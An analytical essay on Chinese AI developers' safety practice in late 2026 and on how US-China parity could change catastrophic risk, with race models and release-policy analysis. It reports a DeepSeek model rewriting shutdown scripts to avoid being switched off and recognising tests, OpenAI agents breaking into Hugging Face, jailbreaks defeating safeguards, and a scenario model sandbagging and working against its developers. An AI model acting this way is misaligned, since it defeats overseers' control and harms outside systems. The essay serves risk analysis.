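Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 shows how far Chinese safety practice had advanced by the end of the summer. Z.ai had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company's own tests in August put the model ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one hacking benchmark and behind only those two on another. Z.ai published the scores and at first gave access only to selected security partners. Both steps are part of frontier safety practice, but Z.ai had not published a threshold, so outsiders could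 not tell what score would have made it withhold the model.

In late September Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reported that Anthropic had found weak safeguards and could easily get harmful content from the model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Z.ai had not published any test results on how well its safeguards worked, which it could have used to respond.

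## Safety practice since September 2026 and its prospects before parity

SemiAnalysis's count of 857 models ended on 15 September 2026, just as several large Chinese developers were starting to do more about safety. By the end of November, outsiders had tested models from Tencent and DeepSeek for catastrophic risks, Moonshot had deliberately weakened a model's hacking ability, Z.ai had released a model in stages, and Alibaba had kept its strongest model closed. Thorbecke takes these five cases as evidence that leading Chinese companies are getting more serious about safety. Some of the measures changed what people could download, or when, but in these cases no company reported cancelling a release because of a test result.

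### Outside tests at Tencent and DeepSeek

Tencent launched its new flagship, Hy4, on 4 November and promised to publish the weights and system cards within days (Tencent, 2026). The weights came out on 20 November with a safety evaluation card, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Thorbecke reports that the system card runs to 81 pages and includes independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Her column doesn't name the evaluators or give their results.

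Customers could therefore use Hy4 for up to 16 days before they could read about its risks. During that time Tencent could still have changed or withdrawn the model, which it can't do now that the weights are public. The card came out in time to inform people who downloaded the weights, but too late for anyone to object. Chang (2026) reported in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent also limited the model's cybersecurity training data to reduce misuse.

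More is known about DeepSeek's results, from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no say over the findings. It compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Thorbecke describes the assessment as a test of whether V4 Pro could escape human control, but that was only one of five areas:

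- **Hacking.** V4 Pro can help users find and exploit vulnerabilities, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- **Biology.** It beats human experts or other human baselines on some tests, and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences.
- **Chemistry.** It knows a lot, but other models did better on difficult reasoning and hazardous compounds.
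- **Manipulation.** Its attempts are easier to spot than those of the April version. It avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but less often than the other models.
- **Loss of control.** It has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. However, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases.

In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models. Its safeguards were a bigger problem. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Additional guardrails restored 18 to 47 points and cut the rate at which the model rewrote shutdown scripts to 12%. But, as with R1's screening system, people who download the weights don't get those guardrails.

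The shutdown result is hard to interpret because the model often recognised that it was being tested. It might behave better in a test than in real use, or it might treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 40%. Concordia AI also had only API access, so it could not test what an attacker could do by retraining the model.

The assessment came out on 26 November. If 0813 stands for 13 August, just as 0424 matches the April release, this version had already been out for 15 weeks. The assessment came too late to affect it but could help DeepSeek with its next model.

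### Moonshot's filter, Z.ai's stages and Alibaba's closed model

Moonshot intervened earlier, removing cyber-related data from both the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the filter scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

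The size of this reduction is easier to judge on CAISI's scale, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. Treating the two scores as chances of solving a typical task gives

$$400 \times \log_{10}\frac{0.905/0.095}{0.81/0.19} \approx 140 \text{ points}$$

In spring 2026, CAISI measured a 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which corresponded to about eight months of progress. At that rate, 140 points is about two and a half months. The conversion is rough because CAISI measured general ability with different tasks, but it suggests that the filter delayed Moonshot's hacking ability by only a few months. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep.

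Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has one big advantage for an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can remove safety training by retraining a model on a few harmful examples, but that models that were not trained on dangerous material resist this much better. It warns that an attacker can still give a filtered model the missing information while it is running.

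Moonshot still planned to publish the weights by 4 November. It said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim barely restricts Moonshot while US models are better at hacking. Even at parity, Moonshot could publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed one without violating it.

Z.ai delayed publishing the full weights of GLM-5.3 until it had finished its safety evaluations. Its security partners tested the model first, and other users then got access through an API. Defenders could use the delay to find and fix flaws in their own software. Attackers eventually got the same weights, and Anthropic's finding of weak safeguards suggests that the evaluations had not led Z.ai to strengthen them.

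In November, Z.ai staff and Concordia AI published Tse and colleagues' risk framework for open-weight models. It turns Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines into three release zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, and in the red zone, it suspends or postpones the release.

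The framework addresses a weakness in copying US practice. A company with a closed model can rely partly on screening users and blocking accounts, but the developer of an open model loses those controls on release. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower danger thresholds for open models, and tests of what a well-equipped attacker could get out of one by retraining it. But they leave the choice of zone to an overall judgement of the model, its possible users and society's defences, rather than a single test score. They also address their recommendations to developers in general, so co-writing them doesn't oblige Z.ai to follow them with its next model.

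Alibaba is the hardest case to judge. Thorbecke reports that it introduced new guardrails for its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. Keeping that version closed keeps the strongest weights away from attackers, whatever the motive. But Alibaba sells cloud services and can earn more from a model that customers can't run elsewhere, and it had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. The decision is therefore weak evidence of a new concern for safety.

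### Years behind in disclosure, months behind in capability

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, included an outside group's tests of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Anthropic published its first safety framework that September. Chinese developers matched GPT-4 long before they published anything comparable to either document.

| Milestone | First US developer | First major Chinese developer | Lag |
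|---|---|---|---|
| A model at GPT-4's level | OpenAI, March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months |
| A system card with outside tests of frontier risks | OpenAI, March 2023 | Tencent, November 2026 | 44 months |
| A framework linking risk levels to release decisions | Anthropic, September 2023 | Z.ai, November 2026 | 38 months |

The disclosure lag, like the capability lag, depends on what counts as catching up. DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in September 2025, 30 months after GPT-4's system card, but they hardly covered catastrophic risks. Anthropic's safety framework was followed 22 months later by one from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not a leading commercial developer. By most definitions, the disclosure lag is still two to four years, compared with six to nine months for capability.

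The gap in safety practice could shrink quickly, because the constraints that hold back Chinese developers' capabilities hardly affect safety work. Anyone can read the US system cards and frameworks, and testing a finished model takes far less compute than training one. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek has five named authors, who tested the model through an API, and the same tests will be available for the next model.

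A follower can also skip intermediate steps in disclosure. If a Chinese company released its next flagship in mid-2027 with a card as good as the best US cards of late 2026, that single release would cut the disclosure lag from more than three years to well under one. The company couldn't skip steps in capability the same way, because it would need enough chips to train the better model.

Documents are the easiest part of safety practice to copy. An outsider can't use a rival's system card to reproduce the rival's protection against theft, or to learn how much commercial pressure its safety team can withstand.

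### Pressures to improve

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested that Chinese developers are not yet technically advanced enough to encounter the risks that worry US companies. Thorbecke quotes him as saying they may need to move faster until they can "also feel the risks". If he is right, developers should improve their safety practice as their models advance, without being forced to.

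The autumn's events partly support Xu. Z.ai staged its release after GLM-5.3 had become very good at hacking, and Moonshot filtered its data after K3 had left a test environment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper warning that AI agents can be "untrustworthy". But capability can't explain the whole delay. Chinese companies passed GPT-4 in May 2024 and published nothing like its system card for another two and a half years. Xu's argument also implies that a company may not act on a risk until after an accident.

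The first edition of the Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, already included loss of control as a risk, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) explains, although Thorbecke credits version 3.0, from September 2026, with adding it. The 2025 edition made preventing loss of control a principle. Version 3.0 specifically addresses autonomous agents, hacking by frontier models and recursive self-improvement, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), and warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI.

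Two editions had covered loss of control before July 2026, when the AI Safety Index gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai each an F for existential safety. A third edition is unlikely to change much by itself. Companies did change their behaviour when the government required content tests before a chatbot could launch, so a law on frontier risks would put much more pressure on them.

Such a law is coming closer, but nobody outside the government knows what it will require. Officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, and by April three groups of legal scholars had published drafts, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Regulators already issued guidelines in May asking developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from misbehaviour by AI agents. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that CAICT, the industry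 ministry's research institute, added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark in February. A law could require companies to pass such tests before release.

Draft export controls from October show how regulation could reach open weights. They would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of tools that look for vulnerabilities. Moonshot announced its filter about a week later, but it must have filtered the data before training K3.1 Pro, so the draft probably wasn't the original reason. The draft does give other developers a reason to filter their training data. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* concluded that the controls would not end open-weight releases.

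Foreign customers give Chinese developers reasons for both more and less caution. European buyers may want outside assessments, and the title of DeepSeek's assessment includes "systemic risk", the European Union's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. But some customers choose Chinese models because they refuse fewer requests. When the model-sharing platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted US models were less useful.

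The US-China talks have put little pressure on companies so far. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down, according to SCSP, a US think tank on technology competition (*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, China's official summary had one line on AI safety, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. An incident channel also helps only after something has gone wrong, and only if both sides use it; Beijing declined the Pentagon's call during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis.

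### Pressures against

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese developers largely depended on foreign chips abroad for frontier training. A developer in that position has less compute to spare for safety research or for guardrails that screen every conversation.

The shortage also affects how companies release models. To keep a model behind an API, a developer has to serve every user itself, which Moonshot couldn't manage with K3. A developer that publishes the weights to relieve the shortage gives up the controls that made the biggest difference in DeepSeek's shutdown test. The November restrictions on overseas data centres slow Chinese developers down, but they could therefore also make careful releases harder.

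Competition makes it more expensive to delay a release. DeepSeek discounted V4 Pro by 75% in spring 2026 and cut its charge for rereading stored text to a tenth of its previous level, which put pressure on Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot, according to *Part 1*, a newsletter analysis of V4. A rival that delays a model for a month of tests loses sales, and prices may have fallen by the time it releases the model. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, by Bloomberg Intelligence's count. Most are far from the frontier, but one careless developer near it could undo the caution of several others by publishing its model's weights.

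Beijing's suspicion of US motives need not prevent Chinese developers from testing their models for safety, because testing doesn't require a slowdown. After Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing AI development worldwide, China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering", and state media called the idea a "Cold War playbook". That reaction may make it awkward for a Chinese company to delay a model on safety grounds. But Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees more common ground between the Chinese government and Anthropic than people assume.

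Priorities inside China are a more serious obstacle. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that one state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. President Xi mentioned AI "loss of control" in a July speech, apparently for the first time in public, but contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that he meant what Western alignment researchers mean by the phrase. The government also wants both open models and security, and had not decided how to balance them, according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Laboratory leaders told Asia Society they had felt no government pressure to close their models.

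Disclosure will probably improve a lot before parity, because it costs companies little, regulators are moving towards it and several companies have already started disclosing more. If parity is at least two years away, each leading developer will release about four more flagship models first, or two if the chip shortage stretches the interval between releases to a year. Whether developers will be willing to hold back a profitable model is much less certain and probably depends on the new law.

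### Signs of real improvement

The clearest sign would be a company publishing a threshold before it runs the tests. Z.ai could say now which hacking or biology results would put GLM-5.5 in the red zone, and who would make the decision. If it chooses the zone only after seeing the results, commercial pressure can influence the choice. A legal threshold would be stronger, because a company could not quietly drop it when a competitor released something better.

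Tests would also have to come earlier. Tencent used a preview version of Hy4 to develop training methods, run experiments and speed up its own software, which raised the model's output rate by 31.8%. Tencent called this an early loop of recursive self-improvement. Some of the most serious loss-of-control risks arise during such work, before any customer sees the model. A company would show that it takes those risks seriously if its system card included tests dated before engineers gave the model access to training systems.

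Before a company publishes a model's weights, outside testers should be able to retrain the model. DeepSeek's assessment did not include that access and was not done before publication. A second group should then be able to reproduce the testers' results. Anthropic's criticism of GLM-5.3 would be easier to assess if Z.ai had published its own safeguard tests and a tester without a competing product had checked them.

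Delaying a release for safety reasons would be convincing evidence of a company's commitment to safety because delays cost money. Over the next few months, though, such announcements will be less reliable evidence, because restrictions on chips or distillation have already delayed models at Z.ai and Tencent, and either company could describe an unavoidable delay as caution. A published test result that crossed a threshold, followed by a fix and a second test, would be much harder to fake.

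The developers that have done least on safety so far will matter as much as the five in the news. ByteDance set up a safety department in October, according to Concordia AI, but that is only a first step. If MiniMax, StepFun and Baidu also began publishing the results of outside tests with each flagship model, a customer or attacker could no longer avoid careful developers by choosing another Chinese model of similar strength.

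## What parity would do to global catastrophic risk

A Chinese developer at parity could raise the risk of a global catastrophe in four ways:

- Its own systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or loss of control.
- Rivals could cut safety work to stay ahead of it.
- US companies would lose the lead that gives them time for safety work.
- It could publish the weights of a model as strong as any in the world.

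Nobody has measured these effects, so most numbers in the examples are assumptions. They help to show which assumptions change the answer.

### One more developer that could fail

Suppose that three US developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that their failures are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%$$

A fourth developer with the same 2% risk raises this to 7.8%. If the fourth developer is less careful and has a 6% risk, the total is

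$$1 - 0.98^3 \times 0.94 \approx 11.5\%$$

Calculated before rounding, 1.9 points of the increase come from the extra developer and 3.8 from its weaker safety practice.

Real failures are probably not independent, because developers train their models in similar ways. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Distillation could also copy a US model's faults into Chinese models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that virtually all the leading Chinese labs distil US models.

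The table shows how correlation changes the example. In the middle row, there is a 1% chance of a shared flaw that makes every developer fail, and the rest of each developer's risk is independent. In the last row, whenever a careful developer fails, all the others fail too.

| Failures | Three at 2% | Fourth at 2% | Fourth at 6% | Added by the extra developer | Added by its weaker practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
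| Independent | 5.9% | 7.8% | 11.5% | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |
| Partly shared | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.8% | 1.0 points | 3.9 points |
| Fully shared | 2.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 0 points | 4.0 points |

Correlation can remove the effect of an extra developer, but weaker practice adds about four points in every row. The fourth developer's level of care therefore matters more than the number of developers.

These figures exaggerate the effect of parity because they compare four developers with three. Chinese developers already exist, and without parity they would probably reach the same abilities some months later. By then they could have learned from other companies' accidents and copied their safeguards. If the Chinese developer's risk were 3% as a follower and 6% at parity, parity would add 2.8 percentage points to the total risk, raising it from 8.7% to 11.5%.

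The 6% is only an illustration, because nobody can convert differences in what companies publish about safety into a ratio of risks. A developer's nationality is also a poor guide to the right number. xAI, for example, is American and received a low grade in the AI Safety Index.

### How a race rewards cutting safety

Parity could also make the US developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models this kind of pressure as a race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works safely with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

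Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't care who wins, while one with $e = 1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter $\mu$ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Beating an equally careful rival is worth $se$ to it. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of $n$, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

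$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, three teams choose a safety level of 0.67 and run a 33% risk of disaster. Four teams choose 0.5 and run a 50% risk.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it has to be fast enough to discourage the runner-up. Call its lead in capability $\Delta$. The runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. That isn't worth doing if $s - \Delta$ is no more than $s(1-e)$, the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

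$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

again up to a maximum of 1. With $e = 0.5$, a lead of 0.25 allows a safety level of 0.5. At parity $\Delta$ is zero, and the leader takes no precautions at all.

The average risk of disaster for $\mu = 1$ follows from the paper's formulas:

| What each team knows | 3 teams, $e=0.5$ | 4 teams, $e=0.5$ | 3 teams, $e=1$ | 4 teams, $e=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 33% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
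| Only its own | 63% | 68% | 75% | 80% |
| Everyone's | 53% | 61% | 75% | 80% |

Information about how capable each team is raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when they need to cut corners. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by being careless, and a leader that sees a close rival has to hurry. AI companies today know a lot about each other's released models, which testers rank within days, but less about unreleased ones.

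An extra team can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters a great deal ($\mu = 6$, $e = 0.5$), a fourth team reduces the risk from 0.9% to 0.6%. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

The model's assumptions only partly fit the present race. In the model, when capabilities are public, only the closest rival affects the leader. Anthropic's closest rivals are American, and the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within about five points on Artificial Analysis's index in late 2026. A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), similarly puts two rivals only a month behind the leading US company. A Chinese developer at parity would then add little pressure of this kind, unless US companies and officials feared its success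 more than they fear each other's. If its arrival raised $e$ from 0.5 to 0.75 for everyone, the risk with four uninformed teams would be 67% instead of 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losing teams can cause one too, their risks add up as in the earlier example. But winning would then be worth less, so teams would have less reason to hurry.

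The model's most important assumption is probably that precautions always slow a team down. If they slowed it only half as much, so that the team with the highest $c - s/2$ won, the risk with four uninformed teams and $e = 1$ would fall from 75% to 50%. Real companies also take more precautions than the formula predicts. It implies that the leader would take almost none with US rivals so close, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work for safety reasons in 2026. The model's prediction of the direction of the pressure is therefore more believable than its prediction of the size.

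### The time that a lead buys

A company with a lead can hold back a dangerous model without falling behind. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, the fictional US leader, OpenBrain, decides not to use its lead this way. China steals the weights of an OpenBrain model in February 2027. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company with about half of OpenBrain's compute, uses the stolen model to speed up its research, and by August it is two months behind.

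In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. For example, adding random noise to the model improves its results on some alignment tasks, which suggests it had been underperforming on purpose. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

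In the ending that follows this vote, OpenBrain's AI eventually kills everyone. In the other ending, the US combines its leading projects and brings in outside researchers, who help build an AI that obeys its makers. The summary of *AI 2027* adds that China's AI is also superintelligent and misaligned by then, but weak enough to accept a deal. In this scenario, a lead helps a country both fix its own AI and bargain with a rival's.

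OpenBrain has more time than the two-month argument implies. DeepCent works at about half of OpenBrain's pace, so it needs about four months to make the progress OpenBrain made in two, unless its research speeds up.

A story can't show how likely such a decision is, but US officials already use the same argument. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank also described an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international efforts to control the pace of automated AI development.

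Amodei published his own plan four days after Bessent's remark. He was worried about recursive self-improvement and about the Hugging Face break-in, and thought that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet in six to 12 months. The plan has three parts:

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
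- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's, and to verify that everyone complies.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, held a similar view. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

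Amodei believed that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. The US lead alone is too short to provide that time. Chhabra put it at six to nine months in July, and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. So even with the present lag, US companies could pause development for a year only if they accepted a Chinese lead or China slowed down too.

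### Beijing's reply

Amodei's essay also called for continued limits on chip sales to China. The foreign ministry warned about "fearmongering", and Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the US wants "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

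Xiang's objection is serious, because if both countries slow down equally, the country that is behind stays behind. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the US restricts China's access to compute.

At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still supported both safety talks with China and keeping the export controls. He also welcomed the new channel for reporting incidents.

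Beijing left some room for talks on two conditions, which China's state broadcaster set out in a post before the September meetings, according to the Center for American Progress. Negotiators would have to separate real security threats from commercial competition, and the US would have to show that any rules also bound its own companies. The think tank considered the second condition mostly met already, partly because Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028.

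Observers disagree about whether parity would make an agreement between the US and China easier. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei argued that if the two countries were neck and neck, both would have strong economic and military reasons to keep developing AI unless there was very strong evidence of danger. But a country with a clear lead may see little reason to negotiate. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China is behind and wants a treaty, but the US shows no interest. Parity would remove Beijing's main objection, because neither side would have to accept a permanent disadvantage. Each side would still have to trust the other not to cheat, though, and cheating for a few months could be enough to win.

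### How much of the lead US companies have used

So far US companies have given up only a little of their lead for safety. After their agents broke into outside systems in July, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. The company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because one had gained limited internet access.

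Anthropic went somewhat further. Parekh reported that it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It also won't use a new frontier model to improve later ones until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in some reinforcement learning, August | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's pause in frontier training and testing, September | 11 days |
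| Anthropic's waiting period for each frontier model | 14 days |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model | at least 6 weeks |
| Waiting period that Amodei proposes for the law | 60 to 90 days |
| Chinese lag in early December 2026 | 6 to 9 months |
| Extra time that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk | 1 to 2 years |

OpenAI's pauses in August and September add up to 25 days, less than a seventh of a six-month lead over China. The company could have paused for that long with a much smaller lead. Losing the lead would therefore have prevented little of the kind of safety work that companies did in 2026, and would matter mainly for longer slowdowns that nobody has tried yet.

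A legal waiting period could use up much more of the lead. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off, and considers Anthropic's 14 days far too short. Six waits of 14 days would total less than three months, but waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, longer than the Chinese lag. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

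A US company that slowed down alone would soon fall behind its American rivals, so the lead over China allows long delays only if the leading US companies slow down together. This is why Amodei wants them to coordinate.

*America First*, a Substack post, argues that slowing US AI development requires a global agreement only if China would otherwise overtake the US. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold US advantage in compute amounts to a lead of one to two years, which would leave plenty of time for a slowdown. The measured lag has been shorter than that, so the US probably has less than a year to spare. At parity it would have no time to spare, and any US slowdown that China didn't match would give China the lead.

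### Open weights at the frontier

*AI 2027* also illustrates why it matters who holds a model's weights. In the scenario, OpenBrain starts selling access to Agent-3-mini, which is very hard to jailbreak, in July 2027. The week before, an outside safety evaluator retrains the model on public data about biological weapons, and it looks alarmingly good at instructing amateurs. Terrorists can't retrain the model while it stays on OpenBrain's servers, but the fictional US government believes that if they had the weights, there would be a significant chance they would destroy civilisation.

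Suppose that 20 groups want to use a model for an attack, and that each has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 9.5\%$$

If the model is available only through its developer, and the developer blocks 18 of the groups, the risk is about 1%. The developer can't block anyone if the weights are public.

Chinese companies already publish their models' weights, so the effect of parity would be to give defenders less time to prepare. While open models are months behind, software companies can use a stronger closed model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a similar one. They would lose that head start at parity. The loss matters most for hacking, because companies can repair software within days or weeks. New vaccines and protective equipment for a whole population can take much longer, so an open model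 that helps with biological weapons would be almost as dangerous if it were six months behind the frontier as if it had reached it.

Parity would also weaken US controls on releases. The US government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. According to the Center for American Progress, the same voluntary framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. Holding back a US model now delays public access to its abilities by months. If a Chinese company published an equally strong model, holding back the US one would achieve very little.

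A Chinese developer at the frontier might not publish its weights. It could earn more from a closed model once it no longer had to compete mainly on price and openness. The government might also restrict open releases on security grounds. Some experts read President Xi's statement in July that AI must be "secure and controllable" as a sign that it could.

### Reasons to expect a small effect

US companies have had the most serious known incidents, and they will probably reach the most dangerous abilities first. The Center for American Progress thinks China's leaders worry more about a US company rushing a release than about their own developers. On this view, most of the risk exists whether or not China catches up.

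This is a good argument about the present, but at parity US companies would no longer reach new capabilities first. It also only slightly lowers the estimate of the risk a fourth developer adds. In the example with independent failures, a Chinese developer with a 6% risk of causing a catastrophe adds 5.6 percentage points to the total instead of 6, because a US developer causes a catastrophe anyway in the other 0.4% of cases.

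In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities such a lead would cover, how long it would last, and why anyone should assume the US could control an AI powerful enough to decide a conflict. These questions count against the idea that only Chinese leadership is dangerous, but they don't show that an extra developer would be less dangerous. If nobody can reliably control such systems, having more companies build them is worse.

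A more hopeful argument is that safety methods spread. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that other companies can adopt what Anthropic publishes, and that competition for staff encourages them to do so. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join. The Center for American Progress wants US companies to publish their alignment and control research even if China doesn't reciprocate, because the research could make Chinese open models safer.

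Publishing safety research would still help, but probably less than before parity, because a follower can copy the leader's solutions to the failures of a new kind of model, whereas a company at the frontier meets those failures at the same time as everyone else. Amodei also thinks that a company has more influence on others' safety practice when it leads, so Anthropic would lose some of that influence if a Chinese developer caught up. Competition for staff also puts less pressure on Chinese companies to improve safety if few of their candidates are considering jobs in San Francisco.

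The Chinese government's desire for control is another reason for optimism, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten the Communist Party's rule. In September the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system for preventing AI security risks. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia said China's central authority over infrastructure and business might help it respond to an AI disaster better than the US could, according to The News International.

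But a government that wants control may still fail to get it. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Party probably believes it already controls its own AI companies, which could make it slow to notice a technical problem inside one of them. Beijing also wants AI adopted quickly, and local governments offer AI companies money and cheaper rent. Thorbecke adds that Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents, the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that either government is ready for a real loss of control.
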